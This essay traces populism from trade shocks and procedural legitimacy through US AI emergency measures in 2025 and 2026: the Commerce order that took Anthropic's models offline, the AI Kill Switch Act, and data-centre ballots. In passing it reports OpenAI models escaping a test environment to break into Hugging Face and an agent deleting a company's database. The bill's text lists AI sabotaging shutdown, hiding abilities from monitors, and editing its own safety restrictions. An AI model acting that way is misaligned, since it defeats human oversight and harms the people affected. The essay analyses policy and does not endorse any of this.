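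Autor, Dorn, Hanson and colleagues (2020) studied how Chinese import competition affected voting in the United States in *Importing Political Polarization?* Because American demand also affects imports, they used China's exports to other rich countries to isolate the growth that came from China's own rise. Counties facing more Chinese competition moved towards the Republican presidential candidate between 2000 and 2016. In a separate note on the 2016 election, the same team calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and therefore the presidency, if imports from China had grown half as fast.

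That calculation holds everything else about the election constant. Trump won each of the three states by less than one percentage point, so almost any cause with a modest effect could have decided them. The calculation shows that the trade effect was large enough to matter in a very close election, but it does not explain most of Trump's vote.

The effects in Europe are similar in size. In *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism*, Colantone and Stanig (2018) studied fifteen Western European countries between 1988 and 2007. A one-standard-deviation increase in Chinese competition (roughly the difference between an average district and a distinctly more exposed one) raised the radical-right vote by about 1.7 percentage points, a large gain for parties that averaged around 5 percent at the time. In *Global Competition and Brexit* (2018), they found that a similar difference between British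 regions added about 2 points to the Leave vote.

Choi, Kuziemko, Washington and colleagues (2024) studied NAFTA's effects in *Local Economic and Political Effects of Trade Deals*. They sorted US counties by how much employment in 1990 depended on industries that NAFTA would expose to Mexican competition, then followed them year by year. Employment in the most exposed quarter of counties fell by 5 to 8 percent compared with the least exposed quarter. These counties had long voted Democratic, but by 2000 a majority of their voters backed Republicans for the House.

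Every county in that study was subject to the same fast-track vote, so fast track cannot explain why only some turned against the Democrats. It might still have made people angrier everywhere, which a comparison between counties would miss. The trade studies are good evidence that losses mattered, but they can't rule out that procedure mattered too.

### Where insulation and losses came apart

China's entry into world trade is a better test because Congress didn't use fast track. That authority had lapsed in 1994, so in 2000 Congress considered permanent normal trade relations with China as an ordinary bill. Officials had negotiated China's terms in private, but the bill was public and senators could propose amendments on the floor. They rejected every amendment and passed the bill 83 to 15. American workers still lost jobs to Chinese imports, and the political reaction followed.

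The British welfare cuts after 2010 are a second case in which people suffered losses from decisions that had little insulation from democratic politics. Parliament passed the main benefit reforms in a public bill, which the House of Lords tried to soften. Fetzer (2019) found in *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* that support for the UK Independence Party rose most in the areas, and among the people, that the cuts hit hardest. He concluded that Remain might have won the 2016 referendum without the cuts. Both cases are evidence against the idea that an open legislature protects a government from the backlash.

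Evidence that insulated procedures have an effect separate from economic outcomes comes mainly from the euro crisis. Armingeon and Guthmann's *Democracy in Crisis?* (2014) compared surveys from 26 EU countries between 2007 and 2011. Satisfaction with national democracy and trust in parliament both fell sharply in the countries in most trouble. People who thought the economy was getting worse were less satisfied. But support for national democracy also fell where outside bodies were interfering with national decisions, and the economy did not explain all of that fall.

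This supports the procedural explanation, but the countries under outside supervision also had the deepest crises, and no statistical adjustment can fully separate the effects of supervision from those of the crises. Satisfaction later recovered in Ireland and Portugal, but by then the loan programmes had ended and jobs were returning, so the recovery fits either explanation.

Dissatisfaction with democracy isn't the same as a populist vote, as Portugal shows. The country suffered heavy economic losses and faced strict loan conditions from 2011 to 2014, but no sizeable populist right party emerged. One such party, Chega, later grew from 1.3 percent of the vote in 2019 to more than 22 percent in 2025. By then unemployment was low and creditors were no longer dictating spending cuts, so neither bad outcomes nor insulated procedures would predict the timing of its rise.

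The lending countries are closer to a case of insulated decision-making without losses. The Finns Party rose from 4 percent of the vote in 2007 to 19 percent in April 2011 after campaigning against the Portuguese bailout. Economists and other critics of the euro rescues founded Alternative for Germany in 2013, when German unemployment was low. Still, both parties objected to paying other countries' debts, which is a complaint about an outcome, even if no payment was due yet. Alternative for Germany won just under 5 percent in 2013 and grew much larger only after it turned to immigration.

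### What Leave voters said

Brexit supporters often described their own vote in procedural terms. Lord Ashcroft, a Conservative peer who runs a polling operation, surveyed 12,369 people who had voted in the 2016 referendum and asked them to pick reasons from a list. These were Leave voters' main reasons:

| Main reason for voting Leave | Share |
|---|---|
| Decisions about the UK should be taken in the UK | 49% |
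| Regaining control over immigration and borders | 33% |
| Having no choice about how the EU expanded its membership or powers | 13% |
| Trade and the economy would do better outside | 6% |

Taken literally, the first and third rows mean that around three in five Leave voters cared most about who decides. But "decisions about the UK" can include any decision a voter dislikes, so one voter may choose that answer because of fishing quotas and another because of migration from Poland. It is also more comfortable to give an interviewer that answer than to complain about foreigners.

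Answers changed when people could use their own words. When the British Election Study asked what had mattered most in deciding how to vote, Leave voters used the word "immigration" most often. Many also mentioned sovereignty or control, so voters raised the procedural motive without pollsters suggesting it. Together, the two surveys suggest that many people did not separate what was decided from who had the right to decide it.

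The trade evidence is another reason for caution. British regions that had lost industry to Chinese competition voted more heavily to leave the EU, but few people named Chinese imports as their reason. Leaving was not going to stop those imports, and some prominent Leave campaigners wanted freer trade. If these voters were reacting to lost industry, they blamed the EU for it.

### Experiments that vary both

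Experiments can separate the effect of a procedure from the effect of its result, which surveys and elections can't easily do. Peter Esaiasson and colleagues ran 27 experiments in Sweden in which they varied how a decision was made and whether people got the result they wanted. In many of them, participants read about a proposal to ban religious symbols in local schools. The researchers asked for their opinion, then told them that experts, councillors or a referendum had made the decision, and that the ban had or hadn't passed.

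In other experiments, the researchers gave school classes real money, the equivalent of about $290 on average, to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party. The classes discussed the choice for around twenty minutes and then decided by the method the researchers had assigned.

People accepted a decision more readily when they thought the procedure was fair. But getting the result they preferred had about twice as large an effect on acceptance as having a direct vote instead of a decision by experts or politicians. Few governments can hold a referendum on everything, and whether experts or elected representatives decided rarely made any difference.

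In another experiment, 1,001 Swedish adults read about a local ban on begging, a controversial issue at the time. Getting the result they wanted had a large effect on their acceptance of the decision. Deciding by referendum instead of in the council had a small effect that could have been due to chance.

*Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* reports similar results from two survey experiments, in which people who got the result they preferred found the decision much more acceptable than people who did not. Bernauer, Mohrenberg and Koubi (2020) found in *Do Citizens Evaluate International Cooperation Based on Information about Procedural and Outcome Quality?* that people considered the quality of both the procedure and the outcome when judging international agreements. This is a useful correction to the Swedish results, because voters know less about an international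 negotiation than about a school in their own town and may use the fairness of the procedure to judge whether the agreement will be any good.

In 25 of the 27 Swedish experiments, people who got the result they wanted also judged the procedure to be fairer. Later Swedish research found that people on the losing side were much less willing to believe their representatives had listened to them. So a populist voter may tell an interviewer that the system is closed to people like him because it is, or because decisions have repeatedly gone against him. Zürn relies partly on surveys in which people who feel they have little say vote for populists more often, but these surveys don't show whether that feeling comes from closed procedures or from unwelcome outcomes.

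The experiments have limits too. Swedes trust their institutions more than most people do, and none of the procedures involved a locked reading room or a creditor's deadline. The Swedish team also studied reactions to single decisions, and they accept that fair procedures may build trust over many years. Zürn's argument is about effects over decades, so a twofold difference in a short experiment is little evidence for or against it.

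### Did populists take the power back?

If voters mainly wanted decisions returned to elected bodies, populist pressure should have led politicians to take back many delegated powers. Thatcher, Stone Sweet and Rangoni (2022), in *Reversing delegation?*, looked for such reversals where they thought them most likely, including at international courts, the World Trade Organization, European regulators and Latin American central banks. They found that politicians had attacked all of these bodies but had seldom reduced their formal powers for long.

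No government in Europe's five largest countries abolished an independent regulator without replacing it. Some governments merged agencies, usually giving the new agency broader powers, and some temporarily took back control over prices. Latin American governments sometimes ordered central banks to finance government deficits, but several increased the banks' independence.

Politicians often had easier options than changing the law. The United States blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019. European governments ignored parts of the banking standards they disliked. Some institutions were hard to change because every member state would have had to agree. Thatcher and colleagues add that politicians like having someone else to blame. So the small number of formal reversals doesn't show that voters were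 content. It does count against the Gratton and Edenhofer model, which predicts that majorities will take powers back, unless blocking appointments counts as taking them back.

Regulators have since fared worse. In *The Global Retreat of the Regulatory State?*, Yesilkagit, Papadopoulos and Coban (2025) describe governments in Hungary, Poland, Brazil and Turkey that weakened or took control of regulators, and an American order of February 2025 that subjected independent agencies to White House review. They think regulators are easier targets than courts or central banks because few voters know what regulators do or would defend them. They also say that there is still little research on the subject and that the earlier collection dealt with populists only in passing.

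In most of these cases, power went to a president or prime minister, and legislators gained little. Trump, for example, imposed tariffs by proclamation. If his supporters had objected mainly to being shut out of trade policy, this would have done little to satisfy them.

Zürn would answer that authoritarian populists offer a different kind of control, in which the leader wants what the people want and no procedure is needed between them. An Austrian election poster for the Freedom Party's leader promised this. A voter who believes it may feel that he has regained a say even as fewer people make the decision. His demand is still about who decides, but publishing drafts or restoring amendments would not meet it.

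### How a closed procedure helps to assign blame

Procedure alone seems to have a modest effect on whether people accept a decision. The best evidence for a larger effect comes from countries that lost control over their budgets in the euro crisis. The evidence that losses fed the populist vote is stronger, because it comes from many countries, compares places within the same political system, and also holds where legislatures decided in public.

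But people who suffered the same kind of loss moved towards different parties, depending on whom they blamed and who offered to do something about it. In *Does Trade Liberalization with China Influence U.S. Elections?*, Che, Lu, Pierce and colleagues (2016) found that counties exposed to Chinese competition at first moved towards the Democrats, whose members of Congress were more likely to support limits on imports. Autor and colleagues found that over the longer period, exposed areas with a white majority became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while those with a non-white majority became more likely to elect liberal Democrats.

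Voters don't always blame the party that gave a policy the most votes. More House Republicans than Democrats voted for NAFTA, 132 to 102, yet counties exposed to the agreement turned against the Democrats, whose president had pushed it through. Some voters with protectionist views had begun to leave the Democrats between 1992 and 1994, before most of the jobs disappeared. They were reacting to job losses they expected and to a party they thought had let them down.

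The longer record of financial crises shows that blame matters. In *Going to Extremes*, Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2016) examined more than 800 elections in twenty countries since 1870. Far-right parties increased their vote by about 30 percent on average after a financial crisis, but not after ordinary recessions. A banking collapse followed by a rescue gives people somebody to blame, which an ordinary recession usually doesn't.

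A closed procedure can do the same for a trade deal or a budget cut. An unemployed machinist is unlikely to study fast track, but a candidate can tell him that corporate advisers saw the draft when he could not, as was true in 2015. This makes it easier to believe that somebody arranged his loss. It also gives people who have lost nothing a reason to join him, since they could not see the draft either.

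Campaigners don't need secrecy to find people to blame. They found plenty for China's entry into world trade, which Congress had debated openly. It is also unclear how much secrecy adds to the populist vote, because none of these studies compares the votes of people who suffered the same loss after telling some that the decision was made in secret and others that it was made in public.

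## How AI emergency measures have been received since 2025

In June 2026 the US government issued an emergency order that took AI models away from the public, the only such order so far, and withdrew it after 18 days. Congress had fought over an AI clause in a budget bill a year earlier, and in July 2026 two members of the House proposed a standing power to order shutdowns. These three disputes show who objects to such measures and whether people object to the government's aims or its methods, but they are too few to show how the measures affect votes.

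### A ten-year ban inside a budget bill

On 22 May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget package of more than a thousand pages, mostly about taxes, health care and border enforcement. One clause would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. Its supporters argued that companies could not work under fifty different sets of rules. The clause was not an emergency measure, since it would have removed restrictions on AI, but it shows how a package vote can limit legislators' choices about AI. The House allowed no floor amendments, so members could not remove the clause without rejecting the whole package.

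Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the package, wrote on X on 3 June that she had not known about the clause and would have voted no if she had. The package had passed by one vote, so a no from her would have changed that day's result.

The responsible committee had published the clause eleven days before she voted on it, and 40 state attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress opposing it. The critics of fast track wanted drafts published, but publication does little to help a legislator who has a thousand pages to read and a single vote to cast on all of them.

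The Senate took up the package under rules that prevent a filibuster but let members keep proposing amendments. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee first agreed to a five-year version of the clause with Ted Cruz of Texas, its main backer in the Senate. That version exempted some laws, such as those protecting children. After other opponents of the ban attacked the deal, she dropped it and moved to delete the clause. The Senate deleted it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Cruz voted with the majority, so the margin overstates how many senators disliked the idea.

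In the earlier example of a 100-member chamber, 60 members accept a clause they dislike because they can't strike it. Something similar happened in the House, where at least one member voted for a clause she would have rejected. The Senate could strike the clause and still pass the rest, and it did both on the same day.

The objectors disliked both the aim and the method. Greene said that the clause violated states' rights and that nobody could know what AI would be capable of in ten years. The attorneys general complained that Congress would cancel state laws without replacing them. Both were partly arguing about who should decide, but they also had a stake in the result, because many of their states had AI laws that they could lose.

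The fight made later proposals harder to discuss. In Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026), Joel Thayer of the Digital Progress Institute, a technology policy group, says people now call even a narrow plan to override state AI laws "a gift to big tech" before looking at what it would do. In December 2025, President Trump added to the mistrust with an executive order that threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws his administration considered onerous.

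### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had two new models in use by June 2026. Mythos 5 could find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them. Fable 5 used the same underlying model, with safeguards meant to stop users from accessing those abilities.

In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Kahn (2026) reports that Anthropic received a directive from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It barred every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. The order on its face only restricted exports, but Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone worldwide. Its less powerful models stayed available.

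The department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department had fairly regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) pointed out soon afterwards that the government had not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern, though officials had told the company they had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

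The legal basis became clearer by the end of the month. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a client note from the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when an export might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

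The firm accepted that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But it found no precedent for three parts of the order:

1. Commerce appeared to treat an AI model itself as a controlled technology. Earlier rules had covered only a model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or its source code.
2. It treated use of a model over the internet as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had told companies that remote use of software was not an export.
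3. It applied a rule tied to particular countries to every foreigner in the world.

A bill then before Congress would have given the Commerce Department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors did not think the department already had that power.

The government had a good reason to keep the technique secret, since publishing it would have shown attackers how to use it. That doesn't explain why it also withheld the legal basis, or the standard officials used to decide that the risk was too high.

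Nobody outside could check the facts either. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises an article in which the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein compared the government's account with Anthropic's. The government said that a trusted partner had used the technique to make the model produce a cyber weapon. Anthropic said that the weakness was narrow, that regulators already knew of it, and that competing models shared it. No independent technical standard existed for deciding between the two accounts. Rozenshtein concluded that the United States now had a working kill switch for advanced AI but no rules for when to use it.

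Anthropic objected mainly to how the decision was made. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for such a power just days earlier, along with protections against arbitrary use. The company also disputed the decision itself, arguing that if one narrow weakness could justify a recall, no developer would be able to release a new model.

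Many observers suspected a political motive. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused contract terms that could have allowed their use in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy for the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Just Security noted that Commerce could end this speculation by explaining the threat and saying whether other companies' models had the same problem. In 2015, people who could not see the reasons behind the trade drafts had also speculated about them.

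Some critics thought the aim was wrong as well. Ball found it absurd to keep Britain from using the best American models while favouring exports of advanced chips to China. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, expected the order to drive Chinese-born researchers home and frighten investors. The security researcher Peter Girnus had less sympathy for the company, saying it had described its own product as a munition until a government believed it.

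Ball also guessed that some people who fear AI, perhaps including Anthropic's own employees, might welcome the order because it would slow development. If he was right, the order divided people who agree that governments should be able to stop a dangerous model, and someone who wants to set them against each other could try to widen that disagreement.

In a letter on 26 June, Commerce let "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. It ended the whole directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* (2026). A legal technology firm that used Fable 5 and had staff in Canada had already sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers, and the case was still open when the directive ended. People who relied on the models for their work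 had lost access to them for more than two weeks without a hearing, a vote or an official explanation.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July to give the government its own power to shut down AI systems. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would cover systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, but only if the company running the system offers it to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

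Companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model answering requests, cut off its users or shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use that ability after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds, and excludes anything that happens during structured testing:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
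- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- the system's concealment of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions without permission.

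The Secretary would first consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and the order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The bill also asks the Secretary to consider rules requiring companies to be ready for gentler steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one ability or going back to an earlier version. The company would carry out the order on its own machines, and the Turkish news agency Anadolu explained that the government would not get a button of its own.

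Suppose an order arrives at noon on a Monday. The company has until noon on Wednesday to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and it must obey in the meantime. If it waits until then to ask, the Secretary has until the following Monday to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court and no date on which the order lapses.

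A company that defies an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. Other violations carry fines of up to $2 million a day. A company that barely meets the revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the maximum fine for one day would equal two weeks of that revenue. A company a hundred times larger would lose about 15 percent of its daily revenue. If obeying meant switching the system off, the larger company might lose less money by paying the fine, at least until the Attorney General got a court to intervene.

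The bill would make these decisions more open than the letter of 12 June was. Congress would get a report on every order, and the company would have to tell users about it where practicable. But the bill would not require the Secretary to publish the reasons for an order, and freedom-of-information laws would not apply to the nonpublic information that companies hand over. Congress would not vote on an order before or after it took effect. Only the company could use the bill's appeal procedure, so a customer who lost access would need another law to sue under.

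### Would it have applied to the incidents behind it?

Lieu and Moran cited two recent events: the Commerce order and a break-in that OpenAI disclosed two days before they introduced the bill. During an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models had escaped their closed environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says the bill addresses the problems both events caused.

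The bill excludes structured tests, and the Hugging Face break-in began in one. Both Anadolu and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raised this difficulty. The government might argue that a test ends once the models leave it and attack another company. That reading is sensible, but the bill doesn't say so, and a company's lawyers would dispute it.

The Commerce order fits the bill's terms even less well. Researchers had reportedly found a way for users to get past a model's safeguards. The danger came from what people might do with the model, and officials had not claimed that it had deceived anyone, resisted shutdown or caused great damage. The bill requires the Secretary to find that an incident has occurred, so a serious risk alone is not enough. If the government received the same report again, it might well have to fall back on export law.

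In another respect the bill is very broad. A system triggers it by pursuing an unintended goal, and the definition requires no minimum harm. Lieu has described an AI agent that deleted a software company's database in April while trying to fix a login problem. If the agent ran on a large enough model, a determined Secretary could call the incident a loss of control. The duty to act proportionately ought to rule out a shutdown here, but the company would have to obey the order while it contested it.

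### The sponsors and their critics

Congressman Lieu, in *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch* (2026), treats the Commerce order as his best evidence. He argues that Washington had to improvise with a trade law and could only leave the models alone or force them offline everywhere. He wants Congress to settle the procedure before the next emergency, and he compares the proposed power to recalling contaminated food or unsafe cars. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, one of the groups supporting the bill, adds that companies will release products faster if customers know that someone can stop them.

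Jonathan White gave the opposite advice about Europe, because he thought leaders with special powers in reserve would have less reason to deal with problems early. His warning carries less weight in the United States, where the June order showed that officials will use emergency powers whether or not Congress has designed any for AI. The choice is between a power with some limits and an old one that was not written for this purpose. Passing the bill would not guarantee that officials use the limited power, since the export laws would remain available.

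Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to requiring an AI kill switch as well as to the procedure for using it. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he doubts that officials could use the power fast enough to stop a cyberattack. He expects companies to do only the minimum the government requires, when they might otherwise have competed to be safer. He also points out that Chinese developers would not have to follow the law. These objections would apply however carefully Congress limited the kill switch's use.

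Thierer also objects that an official who can switch off an AI system can interfere with speech, because people use these systems to get information and to communicate. *Reason* cites a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which its supporters abandoned partly because of the same fear. After June, it is easy to picture an administration that has quarrelled with a developer declaring an incident and taking the developer's model offline before a court looks at the evidence.

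In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published in Lawfare, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) warned that kill switch proposals leave it dangerously unclear who decides, what they can shut off, and when a shutdown would be justified. Lieu's bill is clear about who decides and fairly clear about what they can shut off. It is weakest on when a shutdown would be justified, because "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer" could describe anything from a clumsy mistake to an escape.

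An article in the conservative magazine American Greatness attacked the bill's supporters and called the support manufactured. Campaigners often say this about one another, and the charge persuades even readers with no opinion about AI, because it makes every endorsement look like evidence of a plot. Organised groups did help, and Lieu's press release quotes leaders of five advocacy organisations that want tighter control of AI. If a few donors paid for all five, readers would have good reason to want to know, but it wouldn't show that voters' worries are unfounded, any more than union funding showed that the fear of losing a factory job was unfounded in 2015.

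By late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. If Congress doesn't, the sponsors will have to introduce it again. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, an Associated Press report from early December, listed a kill switch among several proposals and found no clear consensus on what a final law would contain.

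House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-ranking post on 18 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, and that Moran will help lead a new cross-party group on AI safety. The group also intends to respond quickly to AI failures by assessing their causes and informing Congress. But Trump can veto a bill, and he has opposed most measures that might slow the industry.

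### What 86 percent of voters support

Lieu says that 86 percent of voters, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, support the kill switch. His office credits the figure to the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for government action on AI risks. Neither his press release nor his article gives the question's wording, the sample size or the survey dates. The wording matters because hardly anyone would oppose an off switch for a machine described as dangerous.

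Even as Lieu describes it, the 86 percent figure covers only half of his bill. He says that voters support requiring companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. The disputed half lets the Secretary of Homeland Security, a member of the president's cabinet, order a shutdown. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which endorsed the bill, conflated the two when he said that Americans overwhelmingly support giving the government this power. They may, but the figure doesn't show it, because a voter can support the requirement on companies and still oppose the Secretary's power.

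Other polls show widespread worry about AI but do not cover that power. The Associated Press reports that 64 percent of Americans said in a September AP-NORC poll that AI was developing too fast. In a Politico poll the same month, cited by Klaassen and Frazier, six in ten adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused.

A useful poll would describe a specific order. Some respondents would read that a named official had shut down a model for two weeks, and others that Congress had voted to do so. The stated reason would also vary, and the sample would include both people who use the model and people who don't. The Swedish experiments on schools and begging suggest that respondents' view of the result would matter more than who decided. But Americans disagree about their officials far more than Swedes do about local councillors,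 so which official is named might matter a lot.

### Data centres on the ballot

Voters got a more direct say on the buildings that house AI systems. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other totals circulated because reporters began writing before the counting ended. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*, for example, counted 45 measures, 33 of which had passed by early the next morning.

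Many of the successful ballot measures against data centres do less than Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) claimed. It said that voters had either banned construction or halted every planned project, but several measures apply only to centres that draw more than 25 megawatts, and a moratorium in Maine lasts 180 days. Some measures were outright bans, and these passed easily. In Ohio, which held about half the votes, the cities of Urbana and Hubbard each banned data centres with more than three-quarters of voters in favour.

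More than half of the measures came from citizens' initiatives, a procedure with very little insulation from the public. Some measures also required officials to win public approval before allowing a project. Supporters' complaints about secrecy resembled those of fast track's opponents. Nicholas Garcia of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, told a Broadband Breakfast panel before the election that companies should stop using non-disclosure agreements to keep project details from the public.

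The only measure that voters rejected would have required Harwood, North Dakota, to hold public hearings before approving large industrial projects. One small city proves little, but its vote is a reason to be cautious about reading these results as a demand for more open procedures.

Asked in their own words why they opposed data centres, people talked mostly about what the buildings would do to them. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 adults, of whom 65 percent opposed construction in their communities. These were the reasons they gave:

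| Reason for opposing data centres | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Damage to the environment | 28% |
| Effects on quality of life, such as noise | 15% |
| Distrust of AI or the AI industry | 13% |
| Higher utility bills | 10% |

Only a minority gave distrust of AI as a reason, although it may have contributed to some of the other reasons. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that people who expect AI to do more harm than good also tended to oppose a data centre nearby. Evan Swarztrauber, a technology policy consultant who was on the same panel as Garcia, called the buildings "the physical manifestation of the technology". Although most Americans don't live near a data centre, they can vote against one more easily than against an AI model.

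### How many votes did AI move?

Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report an NBC News exit poll in which 23 percent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent a "major" factor. Many headlines gave the combined figure, 56 percent. A different poll put the share of votes decided by the issue of AI at just 1 percent.

The most likely explanation for so wide a gap is that the polls used different questions. A voter in Ohio might be angry about petrol prices, corruption and a local data centre. If an interviewer asks how much data centres mattered, she can call them a major factor, along with prices and corruption, and be counted in the 56 percent. If the interviewer asks which one issue mattered most, she says prices and isn't counted in the AI figure. Enough voters like her could produce both results without anyone changing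 their mind.

Some coverage blurred this difference. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) says in its summary line that a majority called data centres "a top issue". That fits the 23 percent who chose "crucial" but somewhat overstates the view of the rest. Nazzaro and Frazin note that the economy, fuel costs, corruption and the state of democracy all ranked higher. The reports also differ on whether NBC asked about data centres alone or about "AI and data centers", and people who are happy using AI might answer the two versions differently.

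Neither kind of question shows how many people changed their vote. Most Republicans in the CBS exit poll opposed a data centre in their area, and most of them voted Republican anyway. In the August survey, opponents of data centres preferred the Democratic House candidate by 48 percent to 25, and the link remained after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographics. That is some evidence of an effect, but people who already disliked Trump may have turned against data centres because he promoted them.

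Candidates behaved as if the issue could win votes. Sherrod Brown made it central to his Senate campaign in Ohio, called his opponent "the face of data centers", and won. According to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans had also promised to be tough on data centres. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, had changed sides during the year and said that the state would stop issuing permits. He still lost, though a Democratic wave that large might have beaten him whatever his position.

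Another reason the 41 local results are hard to generalise from is that data centres reached the ballot mainly in places where people were already worried about them. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counted 21 of the measures in Ohio alone. National polls suggest that opposition is common almost everywhere, but a town with a project nearby is more likely to organise a vote.

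The data centre votes are also weak evidence of how people would react to shutdown orders. A nurse who votes against a data centre because of her electricity bill might be furious when an emergency order disables the software that plans her shifts, while a neighbour who votes the same way out of fear of AI might want the order to last longer.

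## Whether a hostile actor could split the public over AI emergency powers

The nurse and her neighbour voted the same way on the data centre, but they would disagree about a shutdown order. Campaigners look for disagreements like this because splitting an opposing coalition is often easier than winning over its members.

### How campaigns use wedge issues

In *The Persuadable Voter*, Hillygus and Shields studied how American presidential candidates win votes from the other party. They looked for people who disagreed with their own party on an issue they cared about, such as Republicans who supported stem cell research. These people made up roughly a quarter of voters in 2004, according to *In a 'My Campaign' Era, Wedge Issues Trump National Interests*, a summary from Shields's university, the University of Arkansas. They were more likely than other partisans to start the campaign undecided,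 change their minds during it and vote for the other party.

Candidates mostly raised wedge issues where the rest of the country would not notice. These issues hardly ever appeared in messages to a mass audience but were more common in mail to selected households. When Richard Nixon courted white southern Democrats in 1972 by opposing school busing, he had to give Michigan voters much the same message. By 2004, George W. Bush's campaign could divide Michigan voters into dozens of groups, including "terrorism and health care Democrats", and tell each that its concern was one of his priorities.

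It is harder to say whether wedge issues decide elections. Hillygus and Shields estimated that 2.8 million people in 16 closely fought states switched parties in 2004, when Bush's margin across those states was 200,000 votes. But a review in Good Authority, a political science publication, points out that they did not count Democratic and Republican defectors separately, so the two groups may have largely cancelled out. About nine in ten partisans voted for their own party's candidate that year.

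### Who raises them

In Europe, where several parties often govern together, the obvious target is a governing coalition. Van de Wardt, de Vries and Hobolt (2014), in *Exploiting the cracks*, define a wedge issue as one that does not fit the left–right division around which parties are organised and that can divide a governing party or coalition. European integration is one such issue. Many conservatives wanted a single market but disliked giving Brussels more power, while many socialists feared foreign competition but hoped for common labour rules.

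The study used expert ratings of 215 parties in 14 Western European countries between 1984 and 2010. Experts scored how much importance each party publicly gave to European integration, from 1 to 4, and how divided each party was over it, from 0 to 6. If opposition parties raise the issue to hurt the government, they should talk about it more when governing parties are more divided.

Parties that had never been in government talked about Europe more when it divided the governing parties internally. Their importance score rose by about 0.2 for each extra point of division. Opposition parties that had governed before reacted much less, probably because they might later need the governing parties as partners. Governing parties did not talk about Europe more when it divided them. When the governing parties were united, the parties that had never governed gave Europe less attention than any others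 did, which suggests that they took it up to cause trouble for their rivals rather than because they cared about it most.

Van de Wardt and colleagues had also expected opposition parties to exploit disagreements between coalition partners, but found no sign of it. Only splits between a party's leaders and its activists made a difference, possibly because leaders depend on activists to run campaigns and so cannot ignore them. If AI politics works the same way, a hostile actor would gain more by turning Republican activists against the Republican sponsors of a shutdown law than by setting Republican and Democratic sponsors against each other.

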